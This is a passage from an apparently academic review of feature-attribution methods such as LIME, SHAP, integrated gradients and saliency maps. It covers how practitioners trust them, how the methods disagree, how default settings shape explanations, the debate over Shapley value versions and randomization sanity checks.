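These remarks are the most direct evidence that availability itself created trust, but they come from only a few people. Nobody varied popularity in an experiment. Both tools were public and widely used, and every participant saw plots, so the study can't separate the effect of a tool's reputation from that of its plots. A better test would show people the same plot twice, once under a famous package's name and once under an unknown one.

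Trusting a package because thousands of people use it is somewhat reasonable, since someone has probably run into its bugs and reported them. The questions posted on public forums give some idea of which faults users find this way.

Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *From Questions to Insights*, sorted 663 questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow, most of them about LIME and SHAP. The most common topics were fitting a method to a particular model (31%), plotting (30%) and software compatibility (20%). Only 14 questions (2%) were about conflicting explanations. Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the black box*, found a similar pattern in 999 questions from three Stack Exchange sites. Most questions asked how to do something, and 38% were about troubleshooting. Another 20% were about interpreting features, so users did ask about meaning as well as error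 messages. SHAP was by far the most common tool in these questions.

Users can easily notice a crash or a blank plot. But an unfaithful explanation looks much like a faithful one, and a user who runs only one method has nothing to compare it with. A package's popularity is therefore decent evidence that it runs and works as documented, but much weaker evidence that its explanations are faithful.

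The forums understate how much disagreement bothers people. Roy and colleagues also surveyed 52 users of explanation methods, and 37% named disagreement as the problem that most affected their work, the largest share for any problem. They suggest that users deal with technical barriers first and worry about inconsistent explanations once the software works. The difference may also arise because the survey listed disagreement as an option, while someone posting on a forum has to notice it unprompted. Stack Overflow is also better suited to questions about error messages than to questions about which of two working methods to believe.

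Of the twelve improvements listed in the survey, the most popular was better documentation and tutorials, which 56% strongly supported. None of the twelve was a test of faithfulness, but one respondent wanted tools to "acknowledge disagreements and guide users in selecting reliable explanations".

A method probably gains much of its reputation through colleagues. Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023), in *From Discovery to Adoption*, studied how 18 practitioners at a large technology company discovered and adopted interpretability methods for text. The practitioners' tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties, including how to formulate the problem and the social nature of the work. Ashtari and colleagues then tested early design ideas with seven practitioners and concluded that self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates", who would benefit from regular teaching while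 they worked. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, similarly found that interpretability work in companies is often cooperative and aims to build trust between people as well as in models. For that purpose, a method that everyone involved recognises has an advantage over a better but unfamiliar one. Neither study measured how much a colleague's recommendation adds to a user's own judgement.

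### When two methods disagree

The easiest way to check an explanation with a toolkit is to run a second method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree.

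Almost all of them (24) said that the raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They compared the most important features instead, and looked at whether the methods picked the same ones, in the same order and with the same sign. Krishna and colleagues turned this into a set of measures. Let $T_k(E)$ be the $k$ features with the largest scores in explanation $E$, ignoring sign. Feature agreement is the share of them that two explanations have in common:

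$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(E_a) \cap T_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if both methods give it the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. The other two measures use whichever features the user cares about, such as salary and credit score. Rank correlation compares the two orderings as a whole, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

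Suppose one method attributes a loan refusal to debt, income and age, in that order, and another to income, debt and occupation. They share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. But neither shared feature is in the same position, so rank agreement is 0. That score is harsh, since debt and income may be nearly tied. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version that gives partial credit for nearby positions, which would score this case 4/9. They found somewhat less disagreement with it, but still a good deal.

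"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on several kinds of data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For a network that sorts news stories by topic, the paper compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of a typical text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. Two random orderings would score about 0.02, so many of these pairs were not far above chance.

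The results for images depended on the size of the pieces each method scored. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole patches of each photograph, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

Neither number shows which explanation is faithful. LIME and KernelSHAP use the same kind of regression, and here they used the same patches, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients measure different things, so they can disagree even when both are computed correctly. A disagreement does show that at least one of the methods answers the user's question poorly, but most users have not decided exactly what that question is.

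### How people chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues next asked 25 people what they would do about such conflicts. Twelve worked in industry and had also taken part in the interviews, and the other 13 were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and chose which explanation in each pair to rely on.

In 68% of responses, people said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper gives conflicting accounts of how the team picked the examples. The main text says the team chose pairs with high disagreement, but an appendix says it chose the cases with the highest rank correlation. People's choices are more informative. When they saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time.

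Every method's scores appeared in the same style of bar chart, so better graphics can't explain the preference for KernelSHAP. The remaining possible explanations are the content of the charts, the methods' reputations and the theory behind the methods. Participants knew which method had produced each chart and had links to the papers, so only their own account of their reasons can distinguish between these explanations.

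In 33% of the reasons they gave, people cited a method's theory, its stability or the date of its paper, on the view that newer is better. In another 32%, they said that one explanation matched their intuition, so they were judging by plausibility. In 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data, often without saying why. One person preferred SHAP to the plain gradient because it was "more commonly used" for such data.

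The most common reason for choosing KernelSHAP was its suitability for tabular data (36%), followed by familiarity (25%). Its being a better algorithm overall accounted for only 14%, so there is little evidence that SHAP's uniqueness theorem was its main attraction. For integrated gradients, 86% of the reasons cited its paper. Its mathematical basis therefore seems to have helped integrated gradients more than SHAP's did, at least in this small group. People may also give a respectable reason for a choice they made out of habit, and a study of stated reasons can't detect that. An experiment that hid the methods' names would have been a useful addition.

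Participants' answers about their everyday work link packaging to belief most directly. Fourteen had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven of them chose between the explanations using a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five had no clear way to choose, and only two used a measure of faithfulness or something similar. One of the seven explained, "I favor LIME and SHAP because there is well documented packages on GitHub". Good documentation is a sensible reason to use a package, but this person used it to decide which of two explanations to believe.

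### Whether researchers are different

Most of this evidence is about practitioners in companies. Researchers have more time to read the papers and more reason to doubt a method, so they might be harder to persuade.

The best direct comparison of academics with industry users comes from the online study by Krishna and colleagues, which included 13 academics. The academics chose KernelSHAP in about 60% of conflicts, compared with 80% for the industry participants. When LIME and integrated gradients conflicted, the academics preferred neither, while half of the industry participants picked LIME. These choices suggest that the academics were a little more cautious, but they appealed to theory less often (25% of reasons, compared with 42%) and to intuition more often (40%, compared with 26%). The academics were all students or postdocs, and with so few people, any of these differences could be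 due to chance.

The other studies add little evidence. Roy and colleagues surveyed 52 people, half of them academics or AI researchers, but combined their results with everyone else's. Kaur and colleagues observed eleven people, some of them machine-learning researchers, but also didn't report the researchers' results separately. Boggust and colleagues did find people choosing methods by popularity or familiarity, but they conducted only nine interviews.

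The two studies that examined trust most closely, by Kaur and colleagues and by Krishna and colleagues, showed people bar charts and plots of tabular data. A heatmap that traces the outline of a dog may persuade people in ways that a bar chart can't. Published papers are probably a better guide to researchers' trust than these surveys, because they show how often researchers apply a method such as SHAP without reporting a test of it.

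## How default settings decide an explanation

Knowing that a paper used SHAP or integrated gradients is not enough to reproduce its scores. Both methods need something to stand in for an absent feature, and LIME needs rules for making and weighting altered copies of the input. If the user does not set these, the toolkit's defaults apply. Two people can therefore run the same method on the same model and input and get different explanations without either making a mistake.

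Scores should change when the model changes. Salih and colleagues trained four models on data from 1,500 people to recognise who had had a heart attack. All four had similar accuracy, but SHAP ranked body mass index third of ten features for one model and last for two others. These rankings may well be faithful to the models, since equally accurate models can rely on different features. But if only a setting changes, the new scores can't reflect anything new about the model.

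### The baseline in integrated gradients

Each integrated-gradients score is multiplied by $x_i - x_i'$, the difference between a feature's value and its baseline value. With a black image as the baseline, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get a score of zero whatever the network does with them. Even if a network recognises crows by their black feathers, the attribution map will leave the blackest feathers blank. With a white baseline, white pixels get a score of zero instead.

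According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page, the software uses a baseline of zero for every feature if the user supplies none, and by default approximates the integral in 50 steps. The meaning of zero depends on how the user prepared the data. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, zero is black, and the method assigns no importance to black pixels. If the user first subtracted the average pixel value, as is common, zero is the average shade, and pixels of that shade get no importance instead.

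A default baseline of zero can also make an integrated gradients score depend on the input's units. Suppose a model takes a temperature in Celsius and outputs it unchanged. For an input of 20 °C and a baseline of zero, the score is 20. If an equivalent model takes the same temperature as 68 °F and converts it to Celsius itself, the zero baseline means 0 °F, or about −18 °C, and the score rises to about 38. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats it as a basic requirement that switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit should leave a score unchanged. Integrated gradients meets this requirement only if the user converts the baseline along with the data, but a default baseline stays at zero whatever the units.

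Average values are no safer as a baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a person of average height and weight. If the baseline uses those same averages, both features score zero, however much the model relies on them.

Captum's check that the scores add up is off by default. Turning it on wouldn't help here, because any baseline passes as long as the software computes the integral accurately.

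### LIME's weights, patches and copies

LIME stands for "Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations", and the user can choose how local an explanation is by setting the kernel width, $\sigma$ in the formula for LIME's weights. The kernel width controls how quickly a copy's influence falls with its distance from the original.

The function $f(x) = x^3 - x$ has a slope of $-1$ at $x = 0$. Suppose LIME explains it at that point by drawing many samples from a standard normal distribution and weighting them by the formula in the original paper. A kernel width of 0.5 then gives $x$ a score of about $-0.67$, a width of 1 gives 0, and a width of 2 gives $+1$. The narrow kernel's score reflects the downward slope around zero, and the wide kernel's reflects the upward trend further out. Both describe the function correctly at their own scale, but a user who sees only one may draw the wrong conclusion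 about what a small change in $x$ would do.

The original LIME package sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns for tables, 25 for text and 0.25 for images. Its documentation doesn't explain these numbers. The research project DEEL uses 45 in its toolkit Xplique, with a different measure of distance, and warns users to adapt the width to the size of their inputs because otherwise nearly all the weights may fall close to zero.

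Several of the package's other defaults also affect what users see:

- For tables, it draws numerical values around the average of the training data, not around the input in question. This is odd for a "local" method, because most copies of an unusual input will be far away from it.
- For text, it treats every occurrence of a word as one feature and removes them all together. The documentation advises changing this only if the classifier uses word order, but practically every modern language model does.
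- For images, the function that prepares the picture highlights at most five patches, all of which support the class. Evidence against the class doesn't appear unless the user asks for it.

The choice of patches matters because LIME gives each patch a single score. If a hospital's watermark and part of a rib fall into the same patch of an X-ray, the score doesn't show which of them the network used. LIME also hides patches by filling them with a colour, but the documentation has only "TODO" where it should describe that setting.

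The packages differ most in how many altered copies of an input they make by default. The Python toolkit ELI5 and the R version of LIME distributed by tidymodels make as many as the original LIME package. Xplique, Captum and the language-model toolkit Interpreto make far fewer.

| Software | Type of input | Altered copies by default |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Tables and text | 5,000 |
| LIME | Images | 1,000 |
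| LIME for R (tidymodels) | Tables | 5,000 |
| LIME for R (tidymodels) | Images | 1,000 |
| ELI5 | Text | 5,000 |
| Xplique (DEEL) | Images | 150 |
| Interpreto | Text | 100 |
| Captum | Any | 50 |

A user who moves from the original LIME package to Captum and keeps the defaults gets 50 copies of each image instead of 1,000. If the image is cut into 50 patches, the default in the R version, LIME's linear model has 51 numbers to estimate, one for each patch and a constant. Fifty copies aren't enough to determine 51 numbers, so the result depends partly on the penalty that keeps the explanation simple.

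### Why LIME can change between runs

LIME chooses its altered copies of the input at random, and the original package doesn't fix the random seed unless the user does. Running it twice can therefore give two different explanations of the same prediction. For images, the patches may also change, because the package picks a random seed for the segmentation too.

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to this noise because it weights the copies by their distance from the original. A reader objects in notes on the paper, *02 understanding lime*, that this robustness depends on how the weights are chosen. The objection seems right, because a narrow kernel leaves only a few copies with any influence. The number of copies also matters, because random error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size. An explanation based on 50 copies should therefore have at least four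 times the error of one based on 1,000.

Fixing the seed makes the output repeatable, but this only hides the random error by making it the same each time. Running LIME several times with different seeds is more informative because it shows which features keep their rank. If the ranking changes between runs, the user needs more copies or fewer patches.

LIME can also be unstable in a way that using more altered copies of the input won't fix. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviewed earlier experiments and reported that methods that alter the input, such as LIME, give less consistent explanations for slightly different inputs than gradient methods do. Some of that inconsistency could be faithful to the model, which may treat two similar inputs differently.

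### The two versions of SHAP

SHAP can estimate $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, in two ways. The interventional version, also called marginal, draws the absent features from the background data without regard to the known ones. The conditional version, also called observational, draws only values that are consistent with the known features:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

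Here $x_S$ stands for the values of the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the absent ones.

Suppose the model is $f(a, b) = a$, so it ignores $b$. Both features follow a standard normal distribution, and they are always equal in the data. The input is $(2, 2)$.

| Known features | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only $a$ | 2 | 2 |
| Only $b$ | 0 | 2 |
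| Both | 2 | 2 |
| **Scores for $(a, b)$** | **(2, 0)** | **(1, 1)** |

The versions differ only when $b$ is known and $a$ is not. The interventional version draws $a$ from its whole distribution and gets an average of 0. The conditional version sets $a$ to 2 because $a$ always equals $b$. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first therefore gets credit for the whole increase, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1. Both versions' scores add up to 2, so a completeness check can't show which version was used.

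The choice of background data can even reverse a score's sign. For a linear model in which feature $i$ has weight $w_i$ and a background mean of $\mu_i$, the interventional score is

$$\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

If the background mean of $a$ rises from 0 to 3, the score for $a$ changes from 2 to $2 - 3 = -1$. The model and the input are the same, but $a$ now appears to lower the output. If $b$ moves with $a$, the conditional scores for $a$ and $b$ become $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ each.

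A bank that compares a rejected applicant with all applicants might find that the person's income counted in their favour. If it compares the same person with approved applicants only, income might count against them. Both statements can be true, but the applicant needs to know which comparison group the explanation used.

### The dispute over which version is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the interventional version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat the numbers that enter the model as the causes of its output. Changing $b$ while holding $a$ fixed does not change the output of $f = a$, so $b$ should get an attribution of zero. The relationship between $a$ and $b$ in the outside world is irrelevant because the question is about the model.

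Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, and filled in features independently only as an approximation, because the conditional version is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the independent version should have been the definition. They wrote their paper partly to discourage others from replacing it with more accurate conditional estimates.

They also ran tests on linear models, in which the interventional scores had smaller errors. But they took $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ as the correct answer, which is exactly what the interventional version computes, so the tests couldn't have favoured the conditional version. They also left a smoothing setting in the conditional software at its default, which may have increased the conditional scores' errors.

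Sundararajan and Najmi reached a similar view of conditional scores in a different way. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. The conditional version still gave the other seven non-zero scores. In a fairness audit, this could lead someone to wrongly conclude that a model uses a particular feature.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found a problem with estimating conditional scores directly from data. Continuous measurements rarely repeat exactly, so any one of them may be enough to identify the patient. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, and averaging over every order gives all the features equal scores, whatever the model does. Treating similar values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as equal. Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that SHAP's uniqueness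 theorem is meaningless as a justification because the Shapley value has so many versions. They proposed replacing absent features with values from a single baseline, and proved a uniqueness result for that method. But the user then has to choose a baseline, as with integrated gradients.

The main objection to the interventional version is that it tests the model on inputs that could never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with three features, where the third is the product of the first two. If the software fixes the first two and draws the third at random, the third will almost never equal the product of the other two. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet they affect the scores. The paper also cites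 Slack and colleagues (2020), who showed that a model's designer can manipulate explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) raises the related objection that the interventional version ignores how changing one feature may change another in the real world. The paper proposes a third version that uses knowledge about which features cause which, and separates a feature's direct effect from its indirect effect. This may suit someone who has that knowledge, but it gives the user one more thing to specify.

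Conditional scores for unused features can also be useful. A lender might remove race from a model but keep the applicant's neighbourhood, which can stand in for race. The conditional version could then give race a substantial score and reveal its indirect influence, whereas the interventional version would give it a score of zero.

However, the conditional version depends on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes the scores, even if the model's predictions stay the same. In the example above, $a$ gets 2 if it is listed alone, 1 if $b$ is listed too, and $\tfrac{2}{3}$ if a third copy is added. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different scores. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the versions a "catch-22" and advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where their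 meaning is clear.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including SHAP's creators Lundberg and Lee, dispute that the problem is fatal. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), they argue that interventional scores are true to the model and conditional scores are true to the data, so the right version depends on what the user wants to know.

They tested this in two cases. In the first, they trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, then changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by interventional scores. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is replaced with its average.

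In the second, more informative case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to genes the model had ignored. But interventional scores did about as well when the researchers switched to a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

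The interventional version seems better for explaining the model faithfully, because it never assigns importance to a feature that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues also recommend it for most uses of explainable AI. Its weakness is most serious when features are strongly correlated, because the scores then depend heavily on how the model handles impossible inputs. Neighbouring pixels and words are strongly correlated, so the choice is hardest for images and text.

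Researchers have not settled which of the two versions of Shapley values to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and leaves the other out of its comparison.

### Which version the software runs

A SHAP user can switch between versions of the explanation method without realising it. According to the SHAP documentation for tree models, the default setting has been "auto" since release 0.47. The software runs the interventional version if the user supplies background data, and otherwise averages over the trees' branches, as in the fever example earlier. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows that supplying data already triggered the interventional version by then.

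The second setting, "tree_path_dependent", isn't quite the conditional version either. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, but note that it can't credit a feature the trees never use, because the trees hold no information about it. For a tree model of $f = a$, it would give $b$ zero credit. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the method assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree", which need not match the distribution of the data.

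In a GitHub discussion, a developer who knew the argument of Janzing and colleagues still had to ask what SHAP's tree settings computed. A SHAP author replied that the best description of the interventional setting was in a paper that had not yet come out.

The documentation now explains the settings and cites Janzing and colleagues for the interventional one. It also recommends 100 to 1,000 random background examples. This is sensible advice about sample size, but it doesn't address whether a bank should draw the examples from all applicants or only from approved ones.

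Another default determines the units. For a yes-or-no classifier built with XGBoost, SHAP explains the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a "yes". For a scikit-learn random forest, it explains probabilities. A score of 0.5 therefore means different things for the two models, which probably adds to the confusion of users who already misread the axis of SHAP plots. A user who wants probabilities for the XGBoost model has to use the interventional version, the only one that supports them.

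### Whether better settings would be enough

Some results suggest that replacing careless defaults with settings chosen by experts would not fully solve these problems.

Huang and Marques-Silva, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), studied exact Shapley values, so their results are not due to sampling error. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. They found functions for which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value, and others for which a relevant feature has a value of zero. An irrelevant feature can also score higher than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features, there are functions that rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in this way.

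Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has savings or has no debt, and all four combinations of savings and debt are equally common. For an applicant with both savings and debt, savings alone guarantee approval, so debt is irrelevant by Huang and Marques-Silva's definition. But debt still gets a nonzero Shapley value of $-\tfrac{1}{8}$, while savings get $\tfrac{3}{8}$. The two versions of SHAP agree here because the features are independent.

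The score for debt is defensible because it reflects a drop in the chance of approval, from $\tfrac{3}{4}$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}$, when all we know is that an applicant has debt. Of the two definitions, one identifies what guarantees the decision and the other measures what shifts the average output. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls any tool based on Shapley values fundamentally flawed, arguing that the calculation includes sets of features that it should exclude. That conclusion follows only if the user wants to know what guarantees the prediction. The counterexamples also don't show how often the problem arises in real models, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to future work.

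Users often ask whether raising a feature would raise the model's output, or whether the model responds to that feature at all. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the scores from a whole class of methods can't answer such questions better than random guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the usual interventional SHAP meet both conditions. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, as the score of 1 for $b$ shows, but it matches interventional SHAP when they are independent, so it isn't exempt from the result in general.

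The other conditions concern the data and the model:

- The baseline or background data must include values outside the small neighbourhood that the user is asking about. A black image or a typical training set will usually do.
- The possible models must include ones that behave in either of the two ways in question near the input, and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

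Now suppose a user looks at the scores and tries to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all rising models, of correctly answering "rising", and let sensitivity be the same for falling models. For any rule that uses only the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

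An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 2. One model is $f(x) = x/2$, which is rising at the input. Another rises to 2 at $x = 1$ and then follows $3 - x$, so it is falling at the input. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. Moving the baseline to 1 would separate them, with scores of 0.5 and $-1$. But the theorem guarantees that for any baseline outside the neighbourhood, some pair of models like these will share a score.

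This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used SHAP and integrated gradients to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Both methods were close to random guessing in almost every test. Changing the baseline for integrated gradients from zero to each feature's minimum generally helped, but the results were often still near chance.

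Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because the questions were about small changes near the input. On images, no method did much better than chance. But the image tests treated single pixels as features, so they don't rule out better results for larger regions.

These results matter because people do read scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A score near zero doesn't establish that, since positive and negative effects can cancel out.

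Despite the theorem, all these methods still recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient correctly describes sufficiently small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients can also divide up the difference between a prediction and a baseline, if that is what the user wants. Users can answer questions about larger changes by changing the feature and running the model again.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can't change by more than $L$ for each unit of change in a feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random trials on one feature, a simple test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

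$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features the user varies together. For a watermark of ten pixels, and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time. That is 20 times as many runs as the original LIME package uses for an image, but they test something the user has specified.

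## Saliency maps in vision and the randomization tests

Few users will run a model 20,000 times to answer one question, but they can catch a bad explanation method with much less computation by damaging the model and checking whether the explanation changes. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its saliency map for a photograph of a bird looks like the trained network's map, the method can't be showing what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and applied them to all the gradient methods described earlier.

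### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the layer that produces the class scores down to the layer that receives the pixels. After each step, the researchers made a new map of the same image and compared it with the original. For Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, this took 17 steps. In a variant, they randomized a single layer and left the others unchanged.

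Adebayo and colleagues also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. They trained each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

The second test used a new network trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 8. Training continued until the network reproduced more than 95% of these labels. It could do this only by memorizing the images, and it did no better than chance on new ones. If its maps resemble those of a properly trained network, the maps can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

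The researchers measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the scores, with their signs
- the rank correlation of the scores' sizes, ignoring signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness and local patterns of two pictures patch by patch
- the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each part of the picture

As a check on the measures, they compared real maps with random noise for 50 images. All four measures came out close to zero.

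| Method | Weights randomized from the top down | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and broke into pieces |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Outline of the object remained, but signed ranks lost their correlation almost at once | Signs changed, but the outline remained |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stayed the same until the lower layers were random | Map changed, but still marked most of the digit |

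Guided Grad-CAM also failed the first test. The paper originally reported that neither guided method's maps changed at all, even in a fully random network. A software bug partly caused that result, and the table gives the corrected one for guided backpropagation.

Grad-CAM's pass was also less clear-cut than the paper's summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of the two guided methods that failed. The high scores may be due more to SSIM than to Grad-CAM, since two small, blurry heatmaps will look alike in many patches after the software enlarges them.

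### Why integrated gradients looked right

Randomizing the weights left the pictures from integrated gradients very similar but completely changed the signed scores, which makes the results for this method the easiest to misread. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, grouped integrated gradients with guided backpropagation as giving very similar explanations whether or not the weights were random.

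Both things can happen at once because integrated gradients and gradient times input multiply by the input. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white (1) and the rest are black (0), and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients, each as likely to be negative as positive. In both maps, every black pixel scores zero and every white pixel gets some non-zero score. If we ignore the signs, the maps have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because both rank the same white pixels above the same black ones. With the signs, the expected correlation is zero. So the object's shape stays visible even if the gradients contain no information. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors, the products still looked like the images.

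An earlier version of the work, the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by numerical measures. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who helped create integrated gradients, objected in June 2018. Their reply, *A Note about* (2018), repeated the test for integrated gradients on MNIST, and the method passed when they kept the signs of the scores. They also printed the sum of the scores under each map. Completeness ties this sum to the model's output, but the sum is lost when software rescales every map to the same range for display.

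The full paper, published in October, reported correlations both with and without signs. Adebayo and colleagues still warned that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one. Both points can be accepted, since the scores depend on the model but a viewer may not see this in the picture.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, some of whom also developed Captum, ran integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the multiplier $x_i - x_i'$. Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and SSIM was almost half as high. The researchers advised users to compare both versions. But the version without the multiplier is only an average gradient, so it doesn't satisfy completeness.

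They then repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The explanations changed with or without the multiplier, and their typical similarity to the originals was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores in each list to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores tend to cancel in the sum, and the lists contain no outline, such as a bird's, that could remain visible in the explanation.

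Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that the findings for images don't carry over directly to text. This is right about what users see, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because they judged images mainly by SSIM and text by cosine similarity. When they used signed rank correlation, it fell to about zero for both images and text, with or without the multiplier. They also averaged over only ten examples of each kind.

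### Edges and redrawn images

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its failure needs another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues started by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model or training data. For three photographs, the edge detector's output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A viewer could easily mistake the edges of a bird for the evidence that made the network answer "bird", since most people would expect to find the evidence there.

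Even an untrained network's gradient can highlight the edges in an image. For example, suppose a network receives a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. It subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, passes the differences through ReLUs and adds up the results. Only the difference across the edge is positive, so only one ReLU is on. The gradient is $-1$ for the third pixel, $+1$ for the fourth and 0 for the others. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the two-dimensional case for a network with one 3-by-3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the surrounding ReLUs are on, and that pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge.

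In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a random network with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately redraws the input image.

Consider a network with one layer of random filters $w_i$, followed by ReLUs and random weights $V_i$ that lead to a class score. For one small patch $y$ of the image, the two methods compute

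$$\text{gradient} = \sum_i V_i\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}(w_i^\top y > 0), \qquad \text{guided} = \sum_i \max(V_i, 0)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}(w_i^\top y > 0)$$

Both sums include only the filters that the patch switches on. Those filters tend to resemble the patch, because a filter switches on when it points in roughly the same direction as $y$. If the filter weights are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $c$, then

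$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\, \mathbf{1}(w^\top y > 0)\right] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

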